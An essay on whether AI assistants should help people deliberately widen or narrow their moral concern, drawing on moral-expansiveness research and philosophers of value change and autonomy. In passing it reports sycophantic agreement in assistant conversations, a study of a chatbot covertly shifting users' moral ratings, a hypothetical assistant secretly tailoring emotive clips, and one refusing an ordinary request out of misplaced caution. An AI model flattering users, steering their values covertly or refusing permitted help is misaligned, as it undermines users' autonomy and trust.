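# Should AI Systems Help People Deliberately Reshape Their Own Moral Concern?

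## Moral concern and the request to change it

Almost everyone cares about their family. Fewer people think much about strangers abroad, and fewer still about the chickens and fish they eat. People mostly don't choose whom they care about, but some want to change their concern so that they feel more for strangers or animals, or less. They can now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for help. Whether the assistant should help, and on what terms, is partly a philosophical question and partly an empirical one.

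People already ask AI systems for personal advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined a random sample of a million conversations and found that in roughly 6 per cent the user wanted to know what to do in their own life. About three quarters of these dealt with health, careers, relationships or money; ethics, spirituality and personal development were among the smaller topics. The study had no separate category for requests to change one's values, so their number is unknown. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), many users described working through moral dilemmas with a chatbot, while others doubted that AI should have any part in shaping moral or religious beliefs.

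### What moral concern is

Moral concern means caring about a being for its own sake and taking its interests as a reason to act. A farmer who keeps his cows healthy only because sick cows give less milk has no moral concern for them, however well he treats them. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also uses the phrase "for its own sake" to define moral status. An animal has moral status if there is some moral reason, on the animal's own account, to avoid its suffering. Moral concern is a person's attitude toward a being, and a person can have or lack it whether or not the being has moral status. For example, someone may suspect that pigs have moral status and notice that she doesn't care about them.

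This definition is one of several. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) write in *When development constricts our moral circle* that neither philosophers nor psychologists have settled on one, and that researchers look for concern in people's judgements, feelings and actions. These often differ. For example, a man can give to famine relief every month and feel nothing.

A person's moral circle is the set of beings for whom that person has moral concern. The Stoic philosopher Hierocles described concentric circles of duty in the second century, but the modern term owes most to Peter Singer, who argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that the circle should keep widening. Singer drew a single line, with beings either in or out. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) replaced the line with degrees and distinguished the breadth of a person's concern (how many kinds of being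 get any) from its depth (how much each one gets). For example, someone's circle is broad but shallow if they give every animal a little consideration, and deep but narrow if they would donate a kidney to any fellow citizen but would not make even a small effort to help a foreigner.

Moral circles also change when nobody has asked to change them. Marshall and colleagues report that in Germany and the United States, younger children judge that even a stranger is obliged to help a child in need, while older children hold only parents to that duty. Small changes in wording can also matter. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reports that people who decide which beings to exclude end up with larger circles than people who decide which to include. So even an assistant that only asks someone about their circle may affect the answer through its wording.

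### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

Crimston, Bain and colleagues built the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists often use to measure moral concern. Respondents place 30 kinds of being or thing in one of four zones. The inner circle (3 points) is for those whose welfare the respondent feels personally responsible for and obliged to secure. The outer circle (2 points) is for those who deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. The fringes (1 point) are for those who deserve minimal concern and are owed no duty. Anything outside the boundary scores 0, and the respondent regards concern for it as "extreme or nonsensical". Totals run from 0 to 90. Among 117 Americans in the first study, the mean was 44.21 and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) was 12.30.

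The 30 entries fall into ten categories of three, so each category can contribute up to 9 points. The table shows the American averages alongside the scores of two invented respondents, Ruth and Tom. To keep the arithmetic simple, both put all three members of a category in the same ring.

| Category | Entries | US mean | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 8.90 | 9 | 9 |
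| Ingroup | fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 6.40 | 9 | 3 |
| Revered people | president, soldier, charity worker | 5.39 | 6 | 3 |
| Stigmatised people | gay person, person with a mental disability, refugee | 5.35 | 6 | 3 |
| Outgroup | foreign citizen, political opponent, person of another religion | 4.52 | 6 | 3 |
| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 | 3 | 9 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 3.53 | 3 | 6 |
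| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 | 0 | 6 |
| Plants | redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 | 0 | 3 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 44.2 | 45 | 45 |

Ruth and Tom both score 45, about average. Ruth gives the chicken no moral concern and the refugee moderate concern, while Tom puts the chicken in his outer circle and the refugee at the fringes. Their totals don't show this difference.

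Survey respondents divide in much this way. *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, 2021) found across three studies with 985 people that more than a third valued nature above marginalised or stigmatised humans, and that their total moral concern was no different from that of people with the opposite priority. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) analysed multinational surveys of more than 640,000 people and found that at least a quarter put nature ahead of humans, while about 35 per cent did the reverse. Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* also makes the point that moral circles differ in what they include as well as in size. One person may care about every animal alive today and hardly at all about the future, while another cares about humans in every century and about no animals.

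The list of entries matters as much as the arithmetic. The original 30 include no future people or AI systems, though *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) describes later versions that add both. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) presents a ten-item version that keeps one entry per category. It drops the cow and the chicken, leaving the fish as the only commonly farmed animal.

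High MES scores are associated to some extent with behaviour outside the questionnaire. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, two groups of altruists scored higher on moral expansiveness than a comparison group. Crimston, Bain and colleagues gave people the chance to join a letter-writing campaign for the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, and each extra point on the MES went with about 6 per cent higher odds of joining. That estimate was only just statistically significant. Most of the other evidence from the scale's makers concerns what people say they would do, such as hypothetically giving up their lives for others, which is weaker evidence because saying so requires no sacrifice.

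### How to read the experiments

People who score higher on compassion after taking a course in it may have changed because of the course, or they may have been changing anyway. *Evaluating an online self-compassion-based mindfulness course for mothers of autistic children* reports that self-compassion rose, but states that the rise could not be attributed to the course because the study had no control group.

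A randomised trial deals with this by assigning participants by chance either to receive the intervention or to go without it, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. The comparison group is often a waitlist control, whose members get the intervention after the main measurements. A trial with a waitlist is not necessarily randomised. In *Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction (MBSR) and Self Compassion (SC) Training for Parents*, researchers grouped twelve parents by whether they were free in the mornings or the afternoons, and parents with free mornings may differ in other ways. Even when a waitlist trial is properly randomised, people who have just finished a kindness course know what it was for, and they may report more kindness for that reason alone.

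Researchers commonly express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by their standard deviation:

d = (mean of the treated group − mean of the control group) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Compassion‐based interventions in Asian communities*, a pooled analysis of randomised trials, found that compassion training raised self-compassion by 0.86 standard deviations compared with waitlist controls, though only four trials contributed to the figure. A medium effect on the MES is about 6 points out of 90, based on the American standard deviation of 12.30.

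### Four requests

Someone who brings their values to an assistant may want any of four things.

People who ask to change their moral concern may want to find out what they value. A woman choosing between a job abroad and looking after her father may not know which matters more to her, and good questions could help her find out. The danger is that the assistant will just repeat back whatever she said last. Anthropic's researchers judged 9 per cent of guidance conversations sycophantic, meaning that Claude agreed or flattered too readily. The figure was 38 per cent for conversations about spirituality.

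Some people know what they value but fail to live up to it. A man who is convinced that animal suffering matters, but still orders the chicken, could use recipes, reminders and a friend who will ask how it is going. These would help him change his behaviour without changing his values.

Asking to care about something new goes further, because the person wants a concern that they now lack or barely have. Asking to care less is the same kind of request in the other direction. Both are requests for value change, in which the person wants help changing a lasting view of what matters that guides many of their choices. A wish to care less is not necessarily a moral lapse. Marshall and colleagues note that some writers think people should cultivate narrower concern, invoking the old idea of an *ordo amoris*, or proper order of love.

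A request to change one's moral concern can be hard to distinguish from a request for help acting on concern one already has. Someone who asks to start caring about fish may discover after a few questions that she already did, and that she needed help choosing what to buy.

All four requests differ from unrequested persuasion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the chatbot had instructions to guide people's moral ratings without ever telling them in which direction. Experiments like this are evidence of how far a conversation can change someone's moral views, but the participants had not asked for that change. A person who requests a change has at least chosen the goal, though they may not have agreed to every method of reaching it.

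### Ana and Ben

Ana is a hypothetical person who eats meat. She has seen footage from inside chicken farms and believes it is accurate, but it barely moves her. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES), she would place the cow, the chicken and the fish at the fringes of moral concern. She suspects she is missing something and asks an AI assistant to help her care more about these animals.

If Ana got everything she hoped for, those three animals would move to her inner circle and her total would rise by 6 points, about half a standard deviation. A new fondness for trees and coral reefs could also add 6 points, so she could not tell from the total alone whether she had got what she asked for. The source of her indifference is also uncertain. Crimston and colleagues report in their review that people about to eat meat become less likely to include animals within their moral boundary, and they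 explain this as a way to ease the discomfort of harming a conscious being. Perhaps Ana's request would partly undo a bias that comes from eating meat. A sceptic could reply that farm footage also influences feelings, and that neither state is obviously the undistorted one.

Ben, also invented, has the opposite problem. He reads about wars and famines every evening, sleeps badly and is short with his children. He is worn out and asks an assistant to help him care less about distant suffering.

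He doesn't specify what should change. He might want to lose only the nightly dread and keep his judgement that these people matter, or he might want to stop believing that he owes them anything. If the foreign citizen and the refugee moved from his inner circle to his outer one, his total would fall by only 2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 12. Even so, the people who would have received his donations might lose them.

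It is also unclear whether Ben must choose between strangers and his family. Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) found in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* that when people rate each kind of being freely, greater concern for distant ones does not predict less for close ones. When 899 adults had to divide 100 points among the categories, giving more to distant beings necessarily left less for others, though the people closest to them still came first. The free ratings suggest that Ben could care more about strangers without caring less about his family, but his evenings are limited, like the 100 points, so time he gives to strangers leaves less for his family.

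Both of them are using the general assistant they use for recipes and tax forms, rather than an artificial moral advisor, an AI system built to help people reason about moral questions. The assistant could refuse both requests, or first ask why they are making them. It could offer arguments, facts, stories or daily exercises. It could also influence their feelings without their noticing, which might well work faster. The outcome also matters for the chickens and the distant strangers, who are not part of the conversation.

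What may an assistant do for Ana and Ben, and what must it not do?

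## Can people choose to care about something new?

Ana thinks she ought to care about chickens, but she doesn't. An assistant can help her change only if a person can deliberately start caring about something. Some philosophers think nobody can choose a new value. Others think people do it all the time, but disagree about how anyone could choose well.

### Wanting to care

Ana has a second-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as order the chicken. The term "second-order desire" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a 1971 paper, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he argued that other animals also have desires and make choices, but that only humans seem able to form second-order desires.

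Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a doctor who wants to crave a drug, perhaps for a short time, to know what it is like, but doesn't want to take it. Holton's *Free Will XII* gives an example closer to Ana's, in which a person might want to feel the desire to give their money away without wanting to give any away. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a desire to be the one that moves you to act.

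Ana may therefore be asking only to feel sorry for chickens, or she may also want that feeling to change what she buys. Ben keeps opening the news and wishes he didn't want to. He is more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who craves a drug but rejects the craving.

Wanting to care about something doesn't by itself make a person care. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) describes a feminist who concludes that, given her other values, she ought to value a kind of political activism, but who still feels nothing for it. Callard's explanation is that valuing something involves motivation and feeling as well as belief, and that feelings are especially hard to change. Judging that you ought to feel something doesn't usually produce the feeling. Ana is in the same position. She already accepts the argument about chickens, so more arguments for the same conclusion may do little for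 her.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues against treating a person's second-order desires as those of their real self and letting them overrule the person's other attitudes. One of his characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Giang could resolve this conflict either by coming to value frivolity more or by dropping the wish. Pettigrew compares him to someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but doesn't believe that it is below 30°C. That person must change one of these attitudes, but logic doesn't determine which. Ana could likewise resolve her conflict by accepting her indifference. Her second-order desire is a reason to take her request seriously, but it doesn't prove that the change would be an improvement.

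### The puzzle of self-creation

There is also an argument that Ana cannot give herself a new value however much she wants to. Callard adapts it from the philosopher Galen Strawson, who was attacking the idea of moral responsibility. It runs as follows:

1. Any new value either follows from the values a person already has or does not.
2. If it follows from them, the person has only worked out what their old values implied, and has not really changed.
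3. If it doesn't follow from them, it came by accident or from outside influence, and the change is not the person's own doing.
4. So nobody can create a new value in themselves.

Suppose Ana already thinks needless suffering is bad, and she realises that this includes the suffering of chickens. By the second premise, she has only applied an old value to a new case. But she also loves roast chicken, so she could have dropped the principle instead. If she kept it because suffering matters more to her than eating chicken, her choice again followed from her old values. If nothing in her old values favoured either option, she kept it arbitrarily, and Strawson would say she was merely lucky to end up with a better character.

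The second premise looks too strong. Working out what one's values imply can take years and can change how a person acts, thinks and feels, so it seems odd to say that the person is no different afterward. Callard concedes this but replies that it only moves the problem back in time. If Ana's concern for chickens grew out of her concern about suffering, we still have to explain where that earlier concern came from. The same two options apply to it and to whatever came before it, until we reach a small child who was in no position to create anything.

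If Strawson is right, nobody's values are ultimately their own work, and that includes Ana's present indifference. His argument therefore gives no reason to prefer her present values to the ones she is asking for. But it would undermine a common defence of helping her, which is that the change is legitimate because she is its author.

### Callard's answer: aspiration

Callard thinks the second and third premises leave out what she calls aspiration, in which a person who has only an inkling of a value acts in order to grasp it better. Her standard example is a student who wants to love classical music. At first she pinches herself to stay awake at concerts, and arranges to meet a friend there so that she can't slip off to the cinema. Someone who already loved the music would need neither trick, and they make sense for the student only as steps toward no longer needing them.

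Strawson's puzzle rests on two requirements. The old and new selves must be connected, or the change is not the person's own, and the new self must have some value that doesn't depend on the old self's values, or nothing has changed. According to Callard, these requirements conflict only if the old self sets the standard for the new one, as when a smoker resolves to quit and then judges himself by whether he kept the resolution. In aspiration, the new self sets the standard for the old one. The music student judges her present efforts by the standard of the listener she hopes to become, and she expects that listener to understand better than she does why the effort was worthwhile.

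Callard denies that this means the future causes the past. The student's present desires cause her to buy the concert ticket, in the ordinary way, but whether those desires were good ones depends on the future.

Ana fits the description fairly well. Her suspicion that she is missing something is an inkling. She might volunteer at a sanctuary for former farm hens, going the first few times only because she promised a friend. She might read about how hens recognise one another and find it dull at first, then interesting some weeks later. If she then slips and orders the chicken, she will probably think about her own progress before she thinks about the bird. Callard describes the same fault in people who aspire to be kind. When they hurt someone, worrying about their progress makes it harder for them to notice the hurt. Callard accepts this as part of her theory, since someone who is still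 trying to become kind isn't fully kind yet.

Ben is less clearly an aspirant. If he wants to sleep and to stop snapping at his children, he already knows what he wants and why, like someone who joins a gym to get healthy. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and the puzzle doesn't apply to it because it requires no new value. If Ben wants to stop believing that he owes strangers anything, he would be changing his values, but it is unclear what he would be learning to appreciate.

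The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for what they pursue, and no desire for it. That may be true of some music students, but Ana could start from a faint sympathy and build on it.

A more serious objection is that the puzzle applies to the inkling too. Ana's suspicion that she is missing something either follows from what she already valued or came from outside, perhaps from the farm footage. Callard allows that an outside event can start the process, as when someone happens to live in Osaka, eats extraordinarily well and becomes curious about food. But she doubts that this accident explains the years of practice that turn curiosity into a passion. A sceptic will ask why this person kept going when others in Osaka didn't, and will offer the same two answers. Callard then relies on the claim that self-creation is a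 fact of life, so there must be some account of it, but Strawson denies that it is a fact of life.

Callard's description of the process seems right even if it doesn't refute Strawson. People do come to love things by practising them first. But her account gives an aspirant little protection against choosing badly. Someone may have an inkling that a cult offers something valuable, work hard at it, and end up a member who approves of every step. Callard herself says that the value an aspirant pursues may turn out not to be good. Ana's later approval would therefore be weak evidence that she was right to change.

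### What Ana cannot know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), which Pettigrew discusses at length. Some experiences, which Paul calls epistemically transformative, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way. A scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room may know all the physics of colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she steps outside. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values, and becoming a parent can be transformative in both ways.

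This causes trouble for the usual theory of rational choice, according to which Ana should estimate how good each outcome would be for her, multiply that by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. If she can't know what caring about chickens is like until she does, she seems to be agreeing to that life without being able to estimate how good or bad it would be.

Paul's own solution is to ask whether you want to find out what the new experience is like. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, can't decide by imagining the taste, but can decide whether they want to discover it. Ana could likewise ask whether she wants to discover what it is like to care. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything else that makes an outcome good or bad, including its moral value. The objection is especially strong in Ana's case because she wants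 to change out of a suspicion that chickens matter, not out of curiosity about a new feeling. That reason is just as good whether the feeling turns out to be pleasant or miserable.

Pettigrew would have Ana treat her own future reaction as one more uncertain fact. He imagines a prospective parent who learns that 10 per cent of parents rate the experience at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. If these invented figures are a fair guide to his own chances, the expected value is

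0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

which is slightly worse than an alternative worth 0. Ana could make a similar estimate by asking people who came to care about farmed animals as adults.

Paul replies that someone who decides from statistics about other people is alienated from the decision, because it no longer comes from their own point of view. Pettigrew answers that Ana would consult the statistics only because they are evidence about how she herself would react. The philosopher Sarah Moss also worries that Ana can't tell whether she resembles the people in the sample. Those who tried to care and gave up may be hard to find, and the rest may have been soft-hearted to begin with. But Pettigrew points out that a doctor who chooses a treatment from trial results has the same problem, and nobody concludes that patients cannot consent to treatment.

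How much Ana can know beforehand also depends on how new the experience would be. If she has loved a dog, she knows something about caring for an animal, and concern for a hen may be similar. Ben may know even more, since he can probably remember when the news troubled him less.

Ana can consent to a method, such as a month of visits to the sanctuary, and to a range of possible results that someone has described to her honestly. She can also agree to go one step at a time and to stop if she dislikes where it is going. This protects her only partly, because the process may also change the standards she uses to decide. When she decides in the third month whether to continue, she may already care more about hens than she did when she first asked.

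### Weighing two selves

Even a perfect forecast would leave Ana with a problem, because her present and future selves may disagree about which life is better. Pettigrew proposes that she treat herself as a group. Each of her selves rates the life it would be part of, and she takes a weighted average of the ratings. If only the present self and one later self count, and w is the weight on the present self, then

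value of a life = w × (present self's rating) + (1 − w) × (later self's rating)

Suppose Ana now gives a life in which she doesn't change a 6, and would still give it a 6 later. She gives the changed life only a 3, because she likes her present meals and dreads arguments at family dinners. Her wish to care is a reason to change, but it doesn't remove those drawbacks. Once she has changed, she would give the changed life a 9.

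| | Unchanged life | Changed life |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 6 | 3 |
| Ana later, in that life | 6 | 9 |
| Average with weight 0.6 on Ana now | 6 | 5.4 |
| Average with weight 0.4 on Ana now | 6 | 6.6 |

She should stay as she is if her present self gets a weight of 0.6, and change if it gets 0.4. At 0.5 the two lives tie. In Pettigrew's own example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She would rate life as a conservation officer at 5 throughout. She rates life as a police officer at 3 now, but would rate it at 10 once the job had made her value conformity more. The police job rates higher overall as long as her present self gets a weight below 5/7, or about 0.71.

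Pettigrew thinks the present self sets the weights, within loose limits. In an article for LSE he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job that rotates among the staff. Whoever holds it may favour their own projects somewhat but has to consider everyone else's. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short statement of his view, adds that future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them, and that past selves may deserve some if they made sacrifices. In the book he suggests giving more weight to selves with whom one shares more memories, beliefs and values. By that standard, Ana should give a lot of weight to a later self who differs only in caring about chickens, and less to one whose whole outlook has changed.

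These limits don't settle Ana's case, because weights of 0.4 and 0.6 both look reasonable and lead to opposite answers. If she already wants one answer, she can pick the weight that produces it. She can still use the calculation to see what the decision depends on.

The ratings also have to be on the same scale, which is hard to ensure. A rating of 9 is meaningless without its scale, as is a temperature of 40 degrees. Suppose changed Ana uses bigger numbers, so that her 9 is worth only 6 on present Ana's scale. The changed life then scores 3w + 6(1 − w), which is below 6 whenever her present self has any weight, so changing would lose at w = 0.4 as well as at 0.6.

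Pettigrew considers several ways to match the scales. One is to score each self's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1. But then someone who imagined a more horrible torture would automatically value a lemon ice cream more than before, which is absurd. Another is to have Ana imagine being each self in turn and compare, but this requires the insight into her future self that Paul says she lacks. Pettigrew settles on comparing differences. Looking back, Ana might judge that her rating of some life had risen by as much as the gap she used to feel between two other lives. Two such comparisons are enough to fix the scale. The method seems workable for someone who has already changed and remembers how things used to seem, but Ana has to decide beforehand, so she would be guessing at the comparisons.

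The 9 is itself a guess. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards so far that she would wish she hadn't bothered. Similarly, if Ana came to care about chickens, every supermarket might upset her. She might then rate her changed life lower than she rates it now, while still believing she was right to change.

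A more basic weakness is that the average includes other beings only to the extent that one of Ben's selves values them. If he stopped caring about distant strangers, he might well rate his new life at 9, partly because their losses would no longer count in his rating. Ben may be able to use the average to find the choice that is fair to his various selves, but not to judge whether that choice is fair to the strangers.

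### Teacher, executor or neither

These views suggest different roles for a helper. On a simple reading of Frankfurt, Ana's second-order desire is like an instruction, and a good helper carries it out. Callard compares this to medicine, where a patient who doesn't know how to cure herself still knows that she wants a cure and can leave the rest to the doctor. This kind of help suits Ben if he only wants to sleep, but it suits Ana badly because she is not yet sure what she is asking for. A helper who simply installed the feeling would skip the step where she finds out whether she wants it.

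For Callard, an aspirant needs something more like a teacher. The teacher already values what the student is trying to value, and the student relies on the teacher less and less. An AI assistant can set exercises, answer questions and suggest what to read. But it is at best uncertain whether it cares about chickens the way a music teacher cares about music, so it might do better to introduce Ana to people who do. Callard's account also suggests that the teaching has not worked if, after a year, Ana still needs a daily message from the assistant to feel anything for a hen.

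Given Paul's problem, Ana needs someone to tell her honestly what others have experienced and how little that may reveal about her. Under Pettigrew's proposal, she needs someone to ask what her later self might think and show her how the answer changes with the weights. In both cases the helper is neither teacher nor executor. On Pettigrew's view Ana should set the weights, so an assistant that assumed 0.4 without telling her would have made the decision for her. None of this settles whether a change, once made, is Ana's own, which is a question for theories of autonomy. Pettigrew (2021) remarks in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that the questions preference change raises for these theories have hardly been considered.

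## When a change of values is a person's own

Suppose Ana's assistant refuses her request out of respect for her autonomy. It tells her that her indifference to chickens is part of who she is and that an AI system shouldn't alter it. The assistant is assuming that respecting people means leaving their values unchanged, even though its refusal sounds modest.

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts such values with the products of "manipulative or distorting external forces". This definition does not require a person's values to stay the same.

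### Why autonomy cannot mean keeping present values

People's values change whether or not anyone helps. A child who loves animals and plans to be a vet may grow up to be a violinist who hardly thinks about them. Nora Ammann, who has written about AI and value change, argues that adults can't avoid this either. Nobody starts life with a view on everything they will encounter, so people keep meeting things they have never had to value or reject. Before Ana saw the footage, she may have had no attitude toward the inside of a chicken shed.

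Someone could reply that her later attitude was in her all along. Ammann answers with the example of a child who hates violence. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, or to want a strong state that keeps the peace by force. The early feeling is compatible with both, so it can't already contain the adult's values.

An assistant that refuses to help therefore doesn't keep Ana as she is. It leaves her to advertising, friends and the next documentary.

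The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* requires only that an autonomous person be able to assess their values critically, not that they create them, which Strawson thought impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports that some philosophers go further and think self-government includes the capacity to change one's mind on discovering good reason to. On that view, Ana would be less autonomous if her values could never change.

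So respect for autonomy has to be about how a change happens. Ana may judge the result differently by her old values than by her new ones, and an assistant that helped only with changes it liked would be imposing its own values. But if we judge only the process, we may approve a change for the worse, because people sometimes reason their way freely into cruelty.

Most theories of autonomy require competence and authenticity. Competence covers abilities such as reasoning and self-control. The standard has to be low enough to include most adults, so a month of bad sleep doesn't make Ben incompetent. It is still a good reason to deal with his sleep before he revises his view of what he owes to strangers. Authenticity, which means that the values are the person's own, is harder to define, and philosophers have proposed several tests for it.

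### Agreeing beforehand

The simplest test is whether the person agreed to the change in advance. Ana did more than agree, since the change was her idea.

A case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, described in Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), shows what this test misses. Alice, a specialist in addiction, decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so she can study the experience from the inside. She succeeds, but later concludes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and that she should stop. By then she can't get rid of the craving. Nobody tricked or forced her, and she chose every step. Yet it would be odd to say that she is governing herself when she is stuck with a desire she has good reason to want gone.

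Mele criticized an early theory by the philosopher John Christman, on which a desire that developed in the right way remained autonomous permanently. Mele added a requirement that a person has a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge that she should. This gives a sensible result for parents. Most couldn't stop loving their children if they tried, but they don't think they should stop, so the love is still their own.

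Suppose Ana agrees in spring to a programme of visits and reading, and by winter she can't enter a supermarket without panic. She still thinks chickens matter, but she thinks the panic helps nobody and wants it to end. Her agreement in spring doesn't make her panic in winter an expression of her autonomy. An assistant that pointed to her original request as a reason to carry on would make the mistake that Mele found in Christman's early theory.

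Mele's requirement protects people who come to regret a change of values, but not people whom the change has left unable to regret it. In discussing mind control, Weimer observes that a manipulator could make an implanted value so central that the victim uses it to judge everything else and rarely questions it. Such a victim would never conclude that she ought to shed the value, so she would satisfy the requirement.

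### Approving afterwards

The assistant can't tell whether a change would be Ana's own just by asking whether she will be glad of it. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) gives the standard counterexample to that test, in which someone manipulates a woman called Beth into wanting to study and wanting to have that desire. She approves of her new self completely because of the manipulation.

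Ana's later approval would be weak evidence too, since whatever changed her values would probably also change what she approves of. Some invented figures show how weak. Suppose that 95 per cent of people who changed through their own efforts approve afterwards, and so do 90 per cent of people whom somebody manipulated. If we start out thinking the two histories equally likely, then

chance that the change was Ana's own, if she approves = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51 per cent

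chance that the change was Ana's own, if she disapproves = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 33 per cent

Ana's approval moves the estimate by about one percentage point, while her disapproval moves it by seventeen. An assistant that checks on her afterwards should therefore give much more weight to a complaint than to thanks.

A person's approval of a change in their values can mislead even when no one has manipulated them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that a person forms, without noticing, to fit what is available. The fox is content with his new opinion, but he holds it only because he couldn't reach the grapes.

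Ben's request looks a little like this. He can't stop the wars he reads about, and it would be a relief to conclude that they are none of his business. Elster distinguished adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from deliberately shaping one's own desires, as the Stoics recommended, and he thought the deliberate kind compatible with autonomy. Ben is acting deliberately, which counts in his favour. But he could set out to feel calmer at night and come to think, without ever deciding to, that distant people don't matter. An assistant could ask him what he would think if helping were easy. If he would care again as soon as a small donation could save someone he had read about, he probably hasn't changed his mind about strangers and only wants to escape feeling helpless.

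Ana's indifference may also be adaptive, if it comes from eating meat. She might have approved of that indifference for years if she had never watched the footage.

Asking for approval at a higher level doesn't solve the problem. If a manipulator can change Ana's desires, he may also be able to change her desires about those desires, and then we need some further attitude to establish that those are her own. Critics of Frankfurt have raised this regress for decades. He accepted the consequence, at least for moral responsibility, writing that if a person stands wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Most people who hear about Beth think it does matter how she came to have her desires.

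### Learning how it happened

Christman answered the regress by looking at the history of a desire. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, explains this with someone who wants a slice of cheesecake. Frankfurt would ask whether she wants to want it, while Christman would ask how she would feel about the desire if she knew where it came from. If she learned that a hypnotist had planted the desire and then felt it was alien to her, it would not be autonomous.

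This is less demanding than approval. Ana might think the footage was crudely edited and wish she had learned about chickens some other way, and still not disown her concern. Christman's question is hypothetical, but the assistant could actually put it to Ana by telling her, at intervals, what it had shown her and why. Suppose it had noticed that clips of chicks affected her more than clips of hens, and had been choosing chicks ever since. On learning this, she might not mind, or she might feel manipulated. Either reaction would be better evidence of whether the change was her own than her general satisfaction would be.

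Killmister's hard case is Meredith, a young woman whose much older partner tells her he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. She thinks it over and decides to have surgery. Meredith might be alarmed to learn that her desire came from a narrow ideal of feminine beauty she grew up with. But if her upbringing shaped her values thoroughly enough, she will approve of both the ideal and the upbringing. Christman's test then has the same weakness as relying on approval after the change, because Meredith uses her current values to judge how she acquired them.

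Killmister thinks this objection is weaker than it looks. Few people have absorbed only one outlook. If Meredith compares the beauty ideal with everything else she cares about and still accepts it, it has arguably become hers. If all her values came from indoctrination, critics who say the real Meredith would object must believe that a real Meredith existed before society shaped her, but most of them deny that there was one.

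The reply works best for partial changes, and Ana's would be partial. She also values honesty, her family's company and not boring people at dinner, and she can use these values to examine her new concern as long as the assistant doesn't change them too. A programme that changed her whole outlook at once would remove that check.

Christman also requires that nothing stopped the person from reflecting properly. His examples of such obstacles include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and the lack of a minimal education. He also mentions manipulation but, as Killmister complains, never explains what counts. That leaves Meredith's case open, since we don't know whether her partner's remark, or the culture behind it, should count as manipulation.

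### How the values arrived

Mele's own theory directly addresses where a value came from. In his example, Ann and Beth are philosophers in the same department. (The earlier Beth, who wants to study, is based on this one.) Ann works long hours and wants no other life. Beth is good at her job but also likes to do other things. The dean wants Beth to work like Ann, so he secretly arranges for brain manipulation that gives her exactly Ann's values. From then on, Beth works as Ann does and is just as happy doing it.

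Nothing in their heads now distinguishes the two women. If Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, the difference must lie in the past. Mele says that Beth's new devotion is compelled, in a technical sense that he marks with an asterisk. As Killmister reconstructs it, an attitude is compelled when all of the following are true:

1. An outside force produced it by going around the person's own capacity to reflect and judge.
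2. Nothing she could realistically do would remove or weaken it.
3. She didn't arrange for this to happen.
4. She has no other attitudes, now or from before, that would support endorsing it, apart from any that are themselves compelled.

The dean's plan meets every condition. Ana's case is different because she already wants to care about chickens, a wish that supports endorsing the result. She may also have arranged the process herself. Mele made an exception for people who do this, like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Mele (2025) keeps a similar exception in *Moral Responsibility*. His latest condition excuses people for what they do after a sudden, radical reversal of their values, but only if they didn't consent to the manipulation that caused it.

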